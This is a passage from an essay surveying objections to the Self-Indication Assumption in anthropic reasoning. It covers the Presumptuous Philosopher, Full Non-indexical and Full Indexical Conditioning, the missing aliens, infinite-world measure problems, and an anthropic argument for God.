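But Olum doubts that theories of such different sizes should start out equally probable. A crank might believe that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies on "other planes". The chance that every reputable scientist is wrong about this is small, but surely greater than 1 in 10^(10^100), so SIA favours the crank's theory unless its prior is even smaller than that. Olum compares him to a stranger who asks for a dollar today and promises you $10 tomorrow. You refuse, and you still refuse when he promises $10 million. If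 you want to maximise your expected winnings, your credence that he will pay must fall at least as fast as the promised sum grows. Perhaps the prior of a cosmological theory should likewise fall in proportion to the size of its universe. T2 would then start out a trillion times less likely than T1, SIA would make the two equally likely, and the physicists would still need their experiment to decide between them.

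Bostrom and Ćirković dismiss this prior as far-fetched in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003). In *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022), the mathematician Olle Häggström is not sure that the dismissal is convincing. The statistician Radford Neal finds the penalty contrived but thinks that equal priors are no better founded. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), he imagines that one theory makes space a torus and the other a sphere with a trillionth of the volume. He argues that our sense of what is plausible comes from life on Earth and gives us no basis for a prior about the shape of the universe.

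That is a fair point about real cosmology, but it does not answer Bostrom, whose example stipulates that the theories start out equally likely. The penalty also has to apply to the size of the universe and not to the number of observers. If it applied to observers, a human future of 200 trillion births would start out a thousand times less likely than one of 200 billion. SIA and birth rank would still cancel each other, and the remaining penalty would lead to the Doomsday conclusion again.

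### The same size, but more crowded

A penalty on size makes no difference if two theories describe universes of the same size but one has more observers. Bostrom and Ćirković compare two such theories, T3 and T4, in a second version of the thought experiment. T4 again has a trillion times as many observers as T3. The physicists run an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of error, and the result favours T3.

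| Experiments favouring T3 | Odds of T3 to T4 under SIA |
|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000,000,000,000 |
| One | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| Two | 1 to 1 |
| Three | 1,000,000 to 1 |

Under SIA, evidence against T4 lowers the philosopher's confidence in it, but slowly. After the first experiment, he should still be willing to risk up to a million dollars on T4 to win one dollar. After the second, he should bet on it only at even money.

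But the table assumes that the experiments' errors are independent. Neal points out that the chance of fraud or incompetence is surely much greater than one in a trillion. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that a shared mistake affects every experiment, no number of repetitions can move the odds by much more than a factor of a billion, so T3 would remain about a thousand times less likely than T4.

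Even so, Neal thinks SIA is right when theories differ only in density, and defends it with a real example. The astronomer L. S. Marochnik proposed that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow region of the galaxy, around stars that keep pace with the spiral arms as they orbit. Suppose this region holds 1% of the stars, and a rival theory allows such planets everywhere. If the two theories start out equally probable, SIA at first makes Marochnik's a hundred times less likely than its rival, because it implies fewer observers. When we discover that the Sun is in the special region, its odds rise a hundredfold, back to even. Leslie objected that such a successful prediction should leave the theory well ahead, as it does under SSA.

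To see what a neutral party would think, Neal imagines that about a dozen intelligent plasma beings live in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true. Those in the Sun do not yet know where in the galaxy they are. When they discover people on a nearby planet, this counts against Marochnik's theory by a factor of a hundred, because few stars have such planets if the theory is true. When they learn that the Sun is in the special region, the odds return to even. Similarly, finding a fish in an acidic lake does not tell you whether the species lives only in acidic lakes. The plasma beings agree with SIA at each step without weighting anything by population.

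After talking to the star-beings, we would have the same astronomical data as they do, so it would be odd for us to favour Marochnik by a hundred to one. A user of SSA can avoid the disagreement by including the star-beings in the reference class. But then the star-beings must favour Marochnik from the start, because they would be less unusual in a universe with fewer planet-dwellers. This is Doomsday reasoning again, and anyone who rejects it has a good reason to accept what SIA implies about density.

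The argument does not extend to Bostrom's original case. A universe with a trillion times as many galaxies also has a trillion times as many star-beings, so they face the same question we do and are no longer neutral. Neal concludes only that there are "no clear grounds" for rejecting SIA over theories that differ in size. The second version of the thought experiment therefore helps SIA's critics by blocking Olum's penalty, but it also moves the dispute to the kind of case where SIA is easiest to defend.

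### Accepting the conclusion

Carlsmith thinks the philosopher's conclusion may be a drawback worth accepting. He compares it to the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. Few philosophers like the repugnant conclusion, but their attempts to avoid it have led them to views that may be worse. Carlsmith suspects the same is true of the Presumptuous Philosopher, but stops short of recommending that we accept its conclusion. The strength of this defence depends on the case against the alternatives.

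In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, Adelstein goes further and denies that the conclusion is implausible. He imagines a googolplex of eggs, of which either all or only a few million hatch into people. If you have just hatched, he argues, you should be almost certain that they all did, because your own egg was otherwise very unlikely to hatch. This is clearest if everyone first spent a few seconds inside their egg thinking about their chances, but he argues that those seconds cannot matter. He then argues that the same reasoning applies to the universe, where the only difference is that possible people do not start out in eggs.

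A critic of SIA will say that the eggs matter because each is an actual thing that might have failed to hatch, whereas T1 does not imply that a trillion trillion trillion actual things failed to become people. The example restates Olum's comparison between existing and being picked from a pool of volunteers, and it will persuade the same readers.

Adelstein also says that nobody should be completely certain of SIA, so even its supporters should take the experiment seriously. Suppose you have 90% credence in SIA and 10% in a neutral rule that treats T1 and T2 as equally likely. Your overall credence in T2 is then about 95%, which is much less presumptuous. If the experiment then favours T1, you could count this against SIA. The result had a probability of 1/2 under the neutral rule but only about one in a million under SIA, so your credence in the neutral rule would rise from 10% to over 99.99%.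 It is debatable whether a rule for forming beliefs can lose credence like a scientific hypothesis. Either way, this reply makes SIA's users less presumptuous only to the extent that they doubt SIA.

### Presumptuousness under SSA

Other replies accept that the philosopher is presumptuous but argue that users of SSA are just as presumptuous. Grace compares the case to a version of Sleeping Beauty in which tails leads to a vast number of awakenings instead of two. A thirder is almost certain of tails on waking, and a halfer becomes almost certain of heads on learning that it is the first awakening. Grace also imagines an Unpresumptuous Philosopher who is unmoved by the number of observers in T2. When the physicists work out where our planet lies in the cosmos under each theory, she becomes almost certain of T1, while her presumptuous colleague becomes undecided again.

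Häggström turns this into a mirror image of Bostrom's story. Humanity has established that it is alone in the universe and has eliminated every risk of early extinction, so it will last until the end of time. T1 and T2 now differ in when time ends, with the same numbers of observers as before. Under SSA, our early birth rank makes T1 a trillion times more likely, so a user of SSA now tells the physicists to cancel their experiment. A user of SIA has no preference between the theories. Häggström concludes that both rules are appallingly presumptuous, and suspects that every alternative will have a similar problem.

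Adelstein adds a case about the past. Archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people lived, all very much like us. A philosopher who uses SSA tells them that their data must be wrong, because it would be too unlikely for us to have been born so late.

These examples count against SSA more than they support SIA, because two rules that both give absurd answers may both be wrong. They also don't count against every version of SSA. If the reference class is minimal, containing only observers who share your exact evidence, SSA favours neither theory in Bostrom's case or in Häggström's, but this version faces the red jacket problem.

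A pair of examples from a LessWrong comment gives more direct support to SIA. In the first, T1 implies that all but one in a trillion galaxies consist entirely of twin stars, and T2 does not. Our galaxy has plenty of single stars, so a user of SSA will reject T1 at odds of a trillion to one without further tests. That seems reasonable, which suggests that such extreme confidence is not always presumptuous. In the second example, T1 implies that deadly radiation makes life impossible in all but one in a trillion galaxies. Our galaxy is again a rare exception if T1 is true, but now only SIA counts this against T1. The commenter thinks it arbitrary to treat the two examples differently. A defender of SSA will answer that people in twin-star galaxies could have seen twin stars, while nobody could have observed a lifeless galaxy from inside it. Bostrom draws the same distinction between actual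 and merely possible observers, and it is no easier to justify here.

### Full Non-indexical Conditioning

Neal proposes to replace both rules with Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC). Under FNC, you take into account everything you remember, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but only as the fact that someone with exactly these memories exists. You ignore the further fact that you are that person. If there are n observers who might have had your memories, and each has a tiny probability ε of having them, then the probability that someone does is

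1 − (1 − ε)^n ≈ nε.

This is proportional to n, so FNC usually gives the same answers as SIA, without using a reference class or possible people. FNC also shows why some apparently presumptuous results are harmless. For example, it gives no extra support to the idea that bacteria are intelligent, because an intelligent bacterium would not have your memories. Weighting hypotheses by population seems to support that idea overwhelmingly, since there are about 10^21 times as many bacteria on Earth as humans.

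FNC favours T2 no less strongly, however, and Neal admits that its confidence can be troubling even when the theories differ about density. In his example, one calculation puts the number of Earth-like planets in our galaxy at a thousand, and another, using a more accurate theory of gravity, puts it at a billion. Allowing for mistakes, you think the two figures equally likely. FNC then favours the billion by a million to one, even though you have not checked your arithmetic.

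Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, press this objection. Suppose that the universe has N sites where life could arise. Life arises at each with probability θ, and goes on to produce conscious observers with probability φ. Alice, who knows nothing except her own memories, wants to estimate θ and φ. Under FNC, her evidence has probability

P(Alice exists) ≈ Nθφε.

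Alice starts with a log-uniform prior, which treats each power of ten as equally likely, so θ is as likely to be between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. This prior is proportional to 1/θ, so multiplying it by θ gives a flat distribution, with 99.9% of the probability above 0.001. Alice would therefore be 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable site in a thousand, even if she had spent her whole life in a prison cell.

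### Full Indexical Conditioning

Brewer and colleagues avoid this by developing an alternative that Neal had mentioned only briefly, Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC). Alice now takes into account both that she exists and that she is the observer whose memories she is examining, as if someone had picked her at random from all observers. If there are M observers in total, then the probability that one of them is Alice is about εM, and the probability of picking her is 1/M. The product is ε for any M of at least 1, so the number of observers drops out. What remains is

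P(Alice exists and is picked) = ε × (1 − (1 − θφ)^N),

where the part in brackets is the probability that the universe contains any observers at all. Alice's existence now counts only against values of θφ so low that there would probably be nobody. With a million sites, this means values well below one in a million. Bostrom reached the same view of what existence can tell us without this mathematics.

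But FIC also brings back the Doomsday argument. If Alice knows that she is the kth human, there is only one place for her in any history that lasts long enough. The probability that she exists no longer grows with the total number of humans, N, while the probability of picking her is still 1/N:

P(Alice exists and is picked) = ε × 1/N, if N is at least k.

A future with a thousand times as many people is therefore a thousand times less likely than it would otherwise be. Brewer and colleagues accept this and call the effect mild when other evidence about the future is strong.

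The table gives the verdicts on Bostrom's case, where nobody knows their cosmic birth rank, and on Häggström's, where everybody does.

| Rule | Bostrom's case | Häggström's case |
|---|---|---|
| SIA or FNC | T2 by a trillion to one | Even |
| SSA with all observers, or FIC | Even | T1 by a trillion to one |
| SSA with the minimal reference class | Even | Even |

Neal's example makes the 1/N factor hard to accept. You live in a Himalayan village of 100 people and learn that it is the highest in the world. You think the world's population is equally likely to be a few million or a few billion. Doomsday reasoning implies that you should now think the larger figure a thousand times less likely, because it would make your altitude more unusual. FIC implies the same. Brewer and colleagues reply to such examples that any statistical method will mislead a few people with unusual data. That is true,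 but the villagers' conclusion looks unreasonable given what they know, whether or not it is false.

They also argue that the choice of reference class does not affect FIC as long as the class is large enough for the question. They show this for proportions, such as the share of people who are Welsh, but the claim does not seem to hold for Olum's coin toss, in which tails adds 990 chimpanzees to the ten humans. If the reference class includes only humans, a human's evidence has probability 10ε × 1/10 on both outcomes, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. If it also includes chimpanzees, the probability of that evidence on tails falls to 10ε × 1/1,000, and the probability of heads rises to 99%.

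### The missing aliens

If SIA or FNC makes abundant life nearly certain, we need to explain why we have seen no sign of other civilisations. The astronomer David Kipping raises this problem for SIA in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026). He argues that because SIA favours a universe crowded with civilisations, its users need something that suppresses observers, and he suggests self-replicating machines that spread between galaxies and leave no room for new civilisations. In his model, machines travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half the universe by now if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched them.

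Let λ be the rate at which galaxies launch such machines, and assume that civilisations arise in proportion to it. The number of civilisations like ours is then proportional to

λ × e^(−kλ),

where k depends on how fast the machines travel and how long they have had. The first factor grows as civilisations become more common, and the second shrinks as the machines take over. The product is largest when kλ = 1, with about 63% of the universe already filled. So SIA favours an intermediate rate instead of the highest possible one.

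Neal had found a formula of the same form twenty years earlier. Someone with your memories can exist only if no other species has colonised the Earth or made itself known to you. The more easily intelligent life arises, the more likely it is that someone like you evolves, but also that another species interferes first. The probability that someone like you exists is highest when the expected number of interfering species is one. FNC therefore does not favour ever higher densities of life, which also limits how confident you should be in the calculation that gave a billion planets.

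The silence is less of a problem for SIA than it first appears, because only observers whose evidence matches yours ultimately count, and your evidence includes an empty sky. SIA therefore gives no support to a universe full of civilisations that can all see one another. Self-replicating machines are one way to have many observers under empty skies. Grace's late filter is another, and Kipping allows that his mechanism is not the only candidate. Civilisations might also be too far apart to notice each other. A larger universe could then hold more of them without making any sky less empty, so the silence would not weaken SIA's preference for T2.

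## SIA in infinite worlds

T1 and T2 both describe finite universes, but space may be infinite. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, points out that standard Big Bang cosmology implies an infinite universe if space has the simplest topology and is flat or open, as measurements suggest. Such a universe would contain infinitely many planets and almost certainly infinitely many observers with exactly your evidence, so a user of SIA would have to multiply its prior probability by infinity.

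### Certainty that the universe is infinite

Suppose one theory implies a universe with n observers and a rival implies a larger universe with N. If the larger one has prior p, its credence under SIA is

pN / (pN + (1 − p)n).

Let n be 10^24 and p be one in a million. If N is 10^30, the two theories are about equally probable. If N is 10^36, your credence in the larger universe is about 0.999999. For any p above zero, this credence approaches 1 as N grows without limit. Anyone who uses SIA and gives an infinite universe a nonzero prior probability must therefore become certain of it.

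Further evidence could not overcome the odds in this case. In the version of the Presumptuous Philosopher with repeated experiments, three results in favour of T3 were enough to change the philosopher's mind, but here the odds are infinite and stay infinite however many times you divide them by a million. Bostrom objects that the size of the universe is "an open scientific question" that nobody can settle just by noticing that they exist.

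Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, is not much troubled that SIA makes us certain the universe is infinite, because current theories suggest that it is. But the objection is to the certainty, and even a true belief can be open to revision. If astronomers found that space curves back on itself, a user of SIA would have to conclude that the astronomers' instruments had misled them. Carlsmith admits that such a discovery would be a strong temptation to abandon SIA.

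Carlsmith also tries to make certainty that the world is infinite easier to accept. If existing is like being picked from a hat that holds infinitely many possible people, you had no real chance of being picked in a finite number of draws. A finite world would still contain people, and SIA would make them infinitely wrong, but you should not expect to be one of them. This argument is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who rejects the comparison to a draw.

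*The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption*, a post on Adelstein's blog Bentham's Bulldog, reaches the same certainty from a different premise, that how likely you are to be one person rather than another does not depend on who else exists. In its example, a 100-sided die leads to one person if it lands on 1 to 99, and to infinitely many if it lands on 100. If everyone else is ignored, being the only person is 99 times as likely as being the first of the infinitely many. The same holds for being the second, the third and so on, but there are infinitely many of these possibilities, so together they have all the probability.

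The premise is attractive, but the conclusion gives a reason to doubt it. Infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1 in the usual way, so each has to be zero or infinitesimal. If they are all zero, you can't get the 99 to 1 ratio by dividing one probability by another. The post accepts that SIA users may have to give up the standard rule for adding infinitely many probabilities, but argues that everyone needs some way to assign credences in an infinite world.

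### Failure among finite worlds

SIA can break down even if every world you consider is finite. Suppose world 1 has two observers with your evidence, world 2 has four, and in general world k has 2^k. Give world k a prior of 2^−k, so that the priors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The SIA weight of world k is then

2^−k × 2^k = 1.

Infinitely many worlds each have the same weight, so the weights add up to infinity and cannot be rescaled to add up to 1. SIA therefore gives no credences. If you reason with the weights anyway, the worlds below any given size have a finite total weight, while the worlds above it have an infinite one. For any number, you would be sure that the population is larger, yet you would also be sure that it is finite.

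A prior that falls faster avoids this. If world k has a prior of 2 × 3^−k, the weights add up to 4, and SIA lowers the probability of world 1 from 2/3 to 1/3. SIA works when the expected number of observers, the average over all worlds weighted by their priors, is finite.

This is a problem for Olum's proposal that a theory's prior should fall in proportion to the size of its universe. Such a penalty offsets SIA's preference for the larger universe when we compare any two theories, but if the list of possible sizes never ends, it produces exactly the series of equal weights above. The penalty would therefore have to be steeper than Olum suggests. It is also hard to combine with a preference for simple theories, because a small increase in a theory's complexity can vastly increase its population. Olum's crank needs only a few symbols to claim that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies, and a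 second crank can add another exponent with a few more.

Carlsmith's version puts a Graham's number of copies of you in your closet. Graham's number comes from a mathematical proof and is far too large to write out with ordinary exponents. He compares the problem to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger like Olum's promises so much that paying him seems worthwhile even if he is almost certainly lying. Anyone can make up a huge number of lives to save, but we do not conclude that lives aren't worth saving. Carlsmith likewise finds the problem worrying for SIA, but not yet a reason to give it up.

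The comparison is fair up to a point, but one common answer to the mugger is not available to SIA. You can refuse to pay if you think there is a limit to how valuable an outcome can be. The equivalent for SIA would be to stop counting observers above some maximum. A human future larger than that would gain no further weight for its size, but your birth rank would still count against it, so the Doomsday argument would return for those futures.

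Gunter extends the penalty to infinite worlds with surreal numbers, a system that adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to the ordinary ones. A finite world with n observers gets a prior proportional to 1/n², and each infinite world gets a prior so small that it offsets its infinite population. After the SIA weighting, the finite worlds together have whatever probability you chose for them at the start, so you can avoid being certain that the universe is infinite. But Gunter chose the prior to get this result, and admits that the limits on the infinite sizes are arbitrary. The prior also makes an infinite universe almost infinitely improbable before you consider your existence, which is not obviously more modest than being certain of it afterwards.

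### Pressing the button twice

Someone who accepts being certain that the universe is infinite still has to decide which infinite universe it is. In an example from Carlsmith, God has a button that creates infinitely many copies of you. He tosses a fair coin and presses the button once on heads and twice on tails. If each press instead made n copies, the probability of tails under SIA would be 2/3 for every finite n.

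With infinitely many copies, the answer depends on how you count. Two infinite collections have the same cardinality if you can pair off their members with none left over. Suppose we number the copies from the single press 1, 2, 3 and so on, and label those from the two presses A1, A2, A3 and B1, B2, B3 and so on. We can then pair A1 with 1, B1 with 2, A2 with 3, B2 with 4, and so on. Every copy has a partner, so by this count tails creates no more copies than heads, and the probability of tails drops to 1/2.

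The same problem affects SIA's ordinary answers. If our universe is infinite, it contains infinitely many people with Sleeping Beauty's exact evidence, whether her own coin lands heads or tails. An extra awakening on tails does not make that infinity any larger, so the thirder loses her reason for favouring tails. Carlsmith credits Christiano with noticing that this is awkward for SIA, since it makes its users certain that they live in an infinite world but leaves them unsure how to reason about one.

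Counting by cardinality would undermine ordinary science too. Bostrom compares two theories of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, one that puts its temperature at 2.7 kelvin and one that puts it at 3.1. If the universe is infinite, infinitely many observers measure 2.7 on either theory, though on the second they do so by mistake, so our measurement of 2.7 would not favour the first. Bostrom's remedy, as with the red jackets, is to compare fractions of observers. But he assumes for simplicity that the number of observers is finite, because a fraction of an infinite population would also have to be defined.

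### Counting in a growing region

One way to define these fractions is to draw a sphere around some point, find the fraction of observers inside it who have a given property, and let the sphere grow. If the fraction approaches the same limit wherever the sphere is centred, that limit can serve as the probability. Suppose people run the Sleeping Beauty experiment on infinitely many planets. In a large sphere, about half the coins land heads, so about a third of the awakenings follow heads, which agrees with the thirder's answer.

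In *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (2016), Dorr and Arntzenius defend this method for simple cases. They imagine an endless plain of black and white houses in a chessboard pattern, with one person locked inside each. Your credence that your house is black should surely be 1/2. A critic can list the same houses with two white ones after each black one, so that the fraction of black houses tends to 1/3. Dorr and Arntzenius answer that such a list has to jump across ever larger distances, while the spheres follow the real layout of space. They think simpler ways of assigning credences are more reasonable, just as simpler theories are.

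But some layouts have more than one simple description. In another of their examples, a wall divides an endless road, with houses 100 metres apart to the west and 10 kilometres apart to the east. The probability of living in the west is 100/101 if you extend the region by equal distances in both directions, but 1/2 if you extend it by equal numbers of houses.

The shape of the region can matter as well. Gunter discusses a plane on which people fill four arms, each ten degrees wide, extending from a centre. The arms take up 1/9 of the area of a growing circle. In a growing square, they take up about 9% if its sides face the arms and about 16% if its corners do. Gunter prefers the circle because the square picks out special directions for no physical reason, and averaging over all orientations of the square gives 1/9 again. This is a good reply, but even circles fail if the population alternates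 between full and empty rings, each as large in area as everything inside it. The filled fraction then keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3 as the circle grows. Gunter thinks it very unlikely that our universe has such a structure.

### From fractions to density

You can use the fractions of observers within a world to estimate where you probably are in it, but SIA also requires comparing worlds. Gunter proposes replacing the number of observers with their density, the number per unit of volume in a growing sphere.

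On this proposal, the answer in Carlsmith's button case depends on where the copies go. Suppose the first press puts a copy of you in every second room of an endless corridor, and the second press fills the gaps. The density of copies is then twice as high on tails, so the probability of tails is 2/3. If each press instead fills a new corridor, the density is the same on both outcomes, and the probability of tails is 1/2.

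Using density also removes the certainty that the universe is infinite, because an infinite universe has no advantage over an equally crowded finite one. The change leaves finite cases alone only when the worlds are the same size, although Gunter presents it as leaving them all alone. If T2 is just a larger universe than T1, with the same number of observers per galaxy, the philosopher has no reason to favour it. The density rule is therefore different from SIA. It keeps the preference for more crowded universes, which Neal thought the easiest part to defend, but drops the preference for larger ones that made the philosopher presumptuous.

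It needs a common unit of volume, though. Two universes might be identical except that everything in one is half the size, and nobody would want that to affect their probabilities. Gunter suggests matching regions by how much information they can hold. This works for a universe made of separate cells, but Gunter leaves the problem unsolved for a continuous one, where even one particle's position can take infinitely many digits to specify.

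According to Dorr and Arntzenius, relativistic spacetime has no useful equivalent of a growing sphere, because the closest equivalents generally already contain infinitely many observers. The problem is most pressing for eternal inflation, a theory in which space keeps expanding and forming new pocket universes. If you count observers up to a fixed time and let that time increase, nearly all of them live in very young, hot pockets, where they form by chance and quickly burn up. Under some other methods, nearly all observers are Boltzmann brains, which form by chance in almost empty space. Cosmologists call the choice between methods the measure problem.

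Dorr and Arntzenius propose averaging over all the simple methods, with more weight on the simpler ones. On the uneven road, equal weights would give a probability of about 0.75 for the west. In eternal inflation, updating on your evidence shifts the weight toward the methods that made that evidence more probable. If one method gives your evidence a probability of one in ten and another gives it one in 10^50, the second hardly matters after you update. Dorr and Arntzenius argue that cosmologists already reason like this when they drop a method that implies that we are burning brains and look for another.

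This is the most practical repair, but it does not rescue SIA. Dorr and Arntzenius use it only to spread credence within a world. Like Brewer and colleagues, they reject a bias toward populous worlds because such a bias would make us confident that life arises easily.

Recent work also questions whether credence should be spread evenly over observers at all. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that rationality does not require this, drawing on Bertrand's paradox, in which "equally likely" gives different answers depending on how you describe the possibilities. The road and the four arms have the same structure. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) considers favouring some observers over others, which would help you avoid concluding that you are a Boltzmann brain. It finds that such a bias creates new puzzles about how to defer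 to known chances.

The LessWrong post *anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* is more cautious and applies SIA-style updating only to local problems. The observable universe is probably too small to contain an exact copy of you, so no infinite counts arise within it. This approach can address the Doomsday argument and the Great Filter, but not Sleeping Beauty or the size of the whole universe.

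### Are the alternatives any better?

Carlsmith's main defence of SIA is that expected utility theory and theories that add up the welfare of whole populations also work well in finite cases and go wrong in infinite ones, yet people still find them useful. SSA also has trouble with infinity. On SSA, your chance of being in any particular finite group within an infinite population is zero, so if you learn enough to place yourself in such a group, you should be certain that the world is finite.

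This helps with the button problem, because every rule that compares groups of observers needs some way to compare infinite ones. It helps less with the other two problems, which arise because SIA multiplies each world's prior by its population. SSA leaves those priors unchanged, so a user of SSA who doesn't know her birth rank can remain undecided about whether the universe is infinite, and she has no difficulty with the worlds of 2^k observers.

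### An argument for God

Adelstein accepts that his existence shows that the universe is infinite, and argues that it is also evidence for God. *We Finally Published the Paper on the Anthropic Argument For God's Existence*, another post on Bentham's Bulldog, announces that he and his co-authors have published the argument as a paper.

The argument relies on some infinities being larger than others. An endless universe of ordinary galaxies would contain as many people as there are counting numbers, a size that mathematicians call aleph-null. There are more real numbers than counting numbers, and more sets of real numbers than real numbers. The number of sets of real numbers is beth-two, and Adelstein argues that there are at least that many possible people. If SIA favours larger infinities the way it favours larger finite numbers, your existence is infinitely more probable if beth-two people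 exist than if only aleph-null do. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would have a reason to create that many people, while a universe without God would probably contain far fewer, so your existence is strong evidence for God.

*Breaking The Fourth Wall*, also on the blog, reports an objection from the physicist Aron Wall, himself a theist. Wall finds SIA plausible and elegant in finite cases but thinks it collapses in infinite ones. The problem affects even everyday predictions. In an infinite world, infinitely many people with your exact evidence will see the sun rise tomorrow, and infinitely many others, such as short-lived Boltzmann brains, will not. If only cardinality matters, the two groups can be the same size, and you have no basis for expecting a sunrise.

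Adelstein uses this point against atheism. He argues that God would place each person in a world that is good for them, which probably means one where their expectations are reliable. He compares this to a case where infinitely many hotel guests each roll a die. In terms of cardinality, as many guests roll a six as roll something else, but each guest should still assign a probability of only 1/6 to having rolled a six.

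The hotel example shows that probabilities can depend on something other than cardinality, as they do when a guest rolls a die. An atheist can then say that deceived observers are rare in any large region of space, and expect the sun to rise for that reason. But if density or chance settles such questions, it is no longer clear why a world with beth-two people should be more probable than one with aleph-null, as Adelstein needs it to be when he compares theism with atheism.
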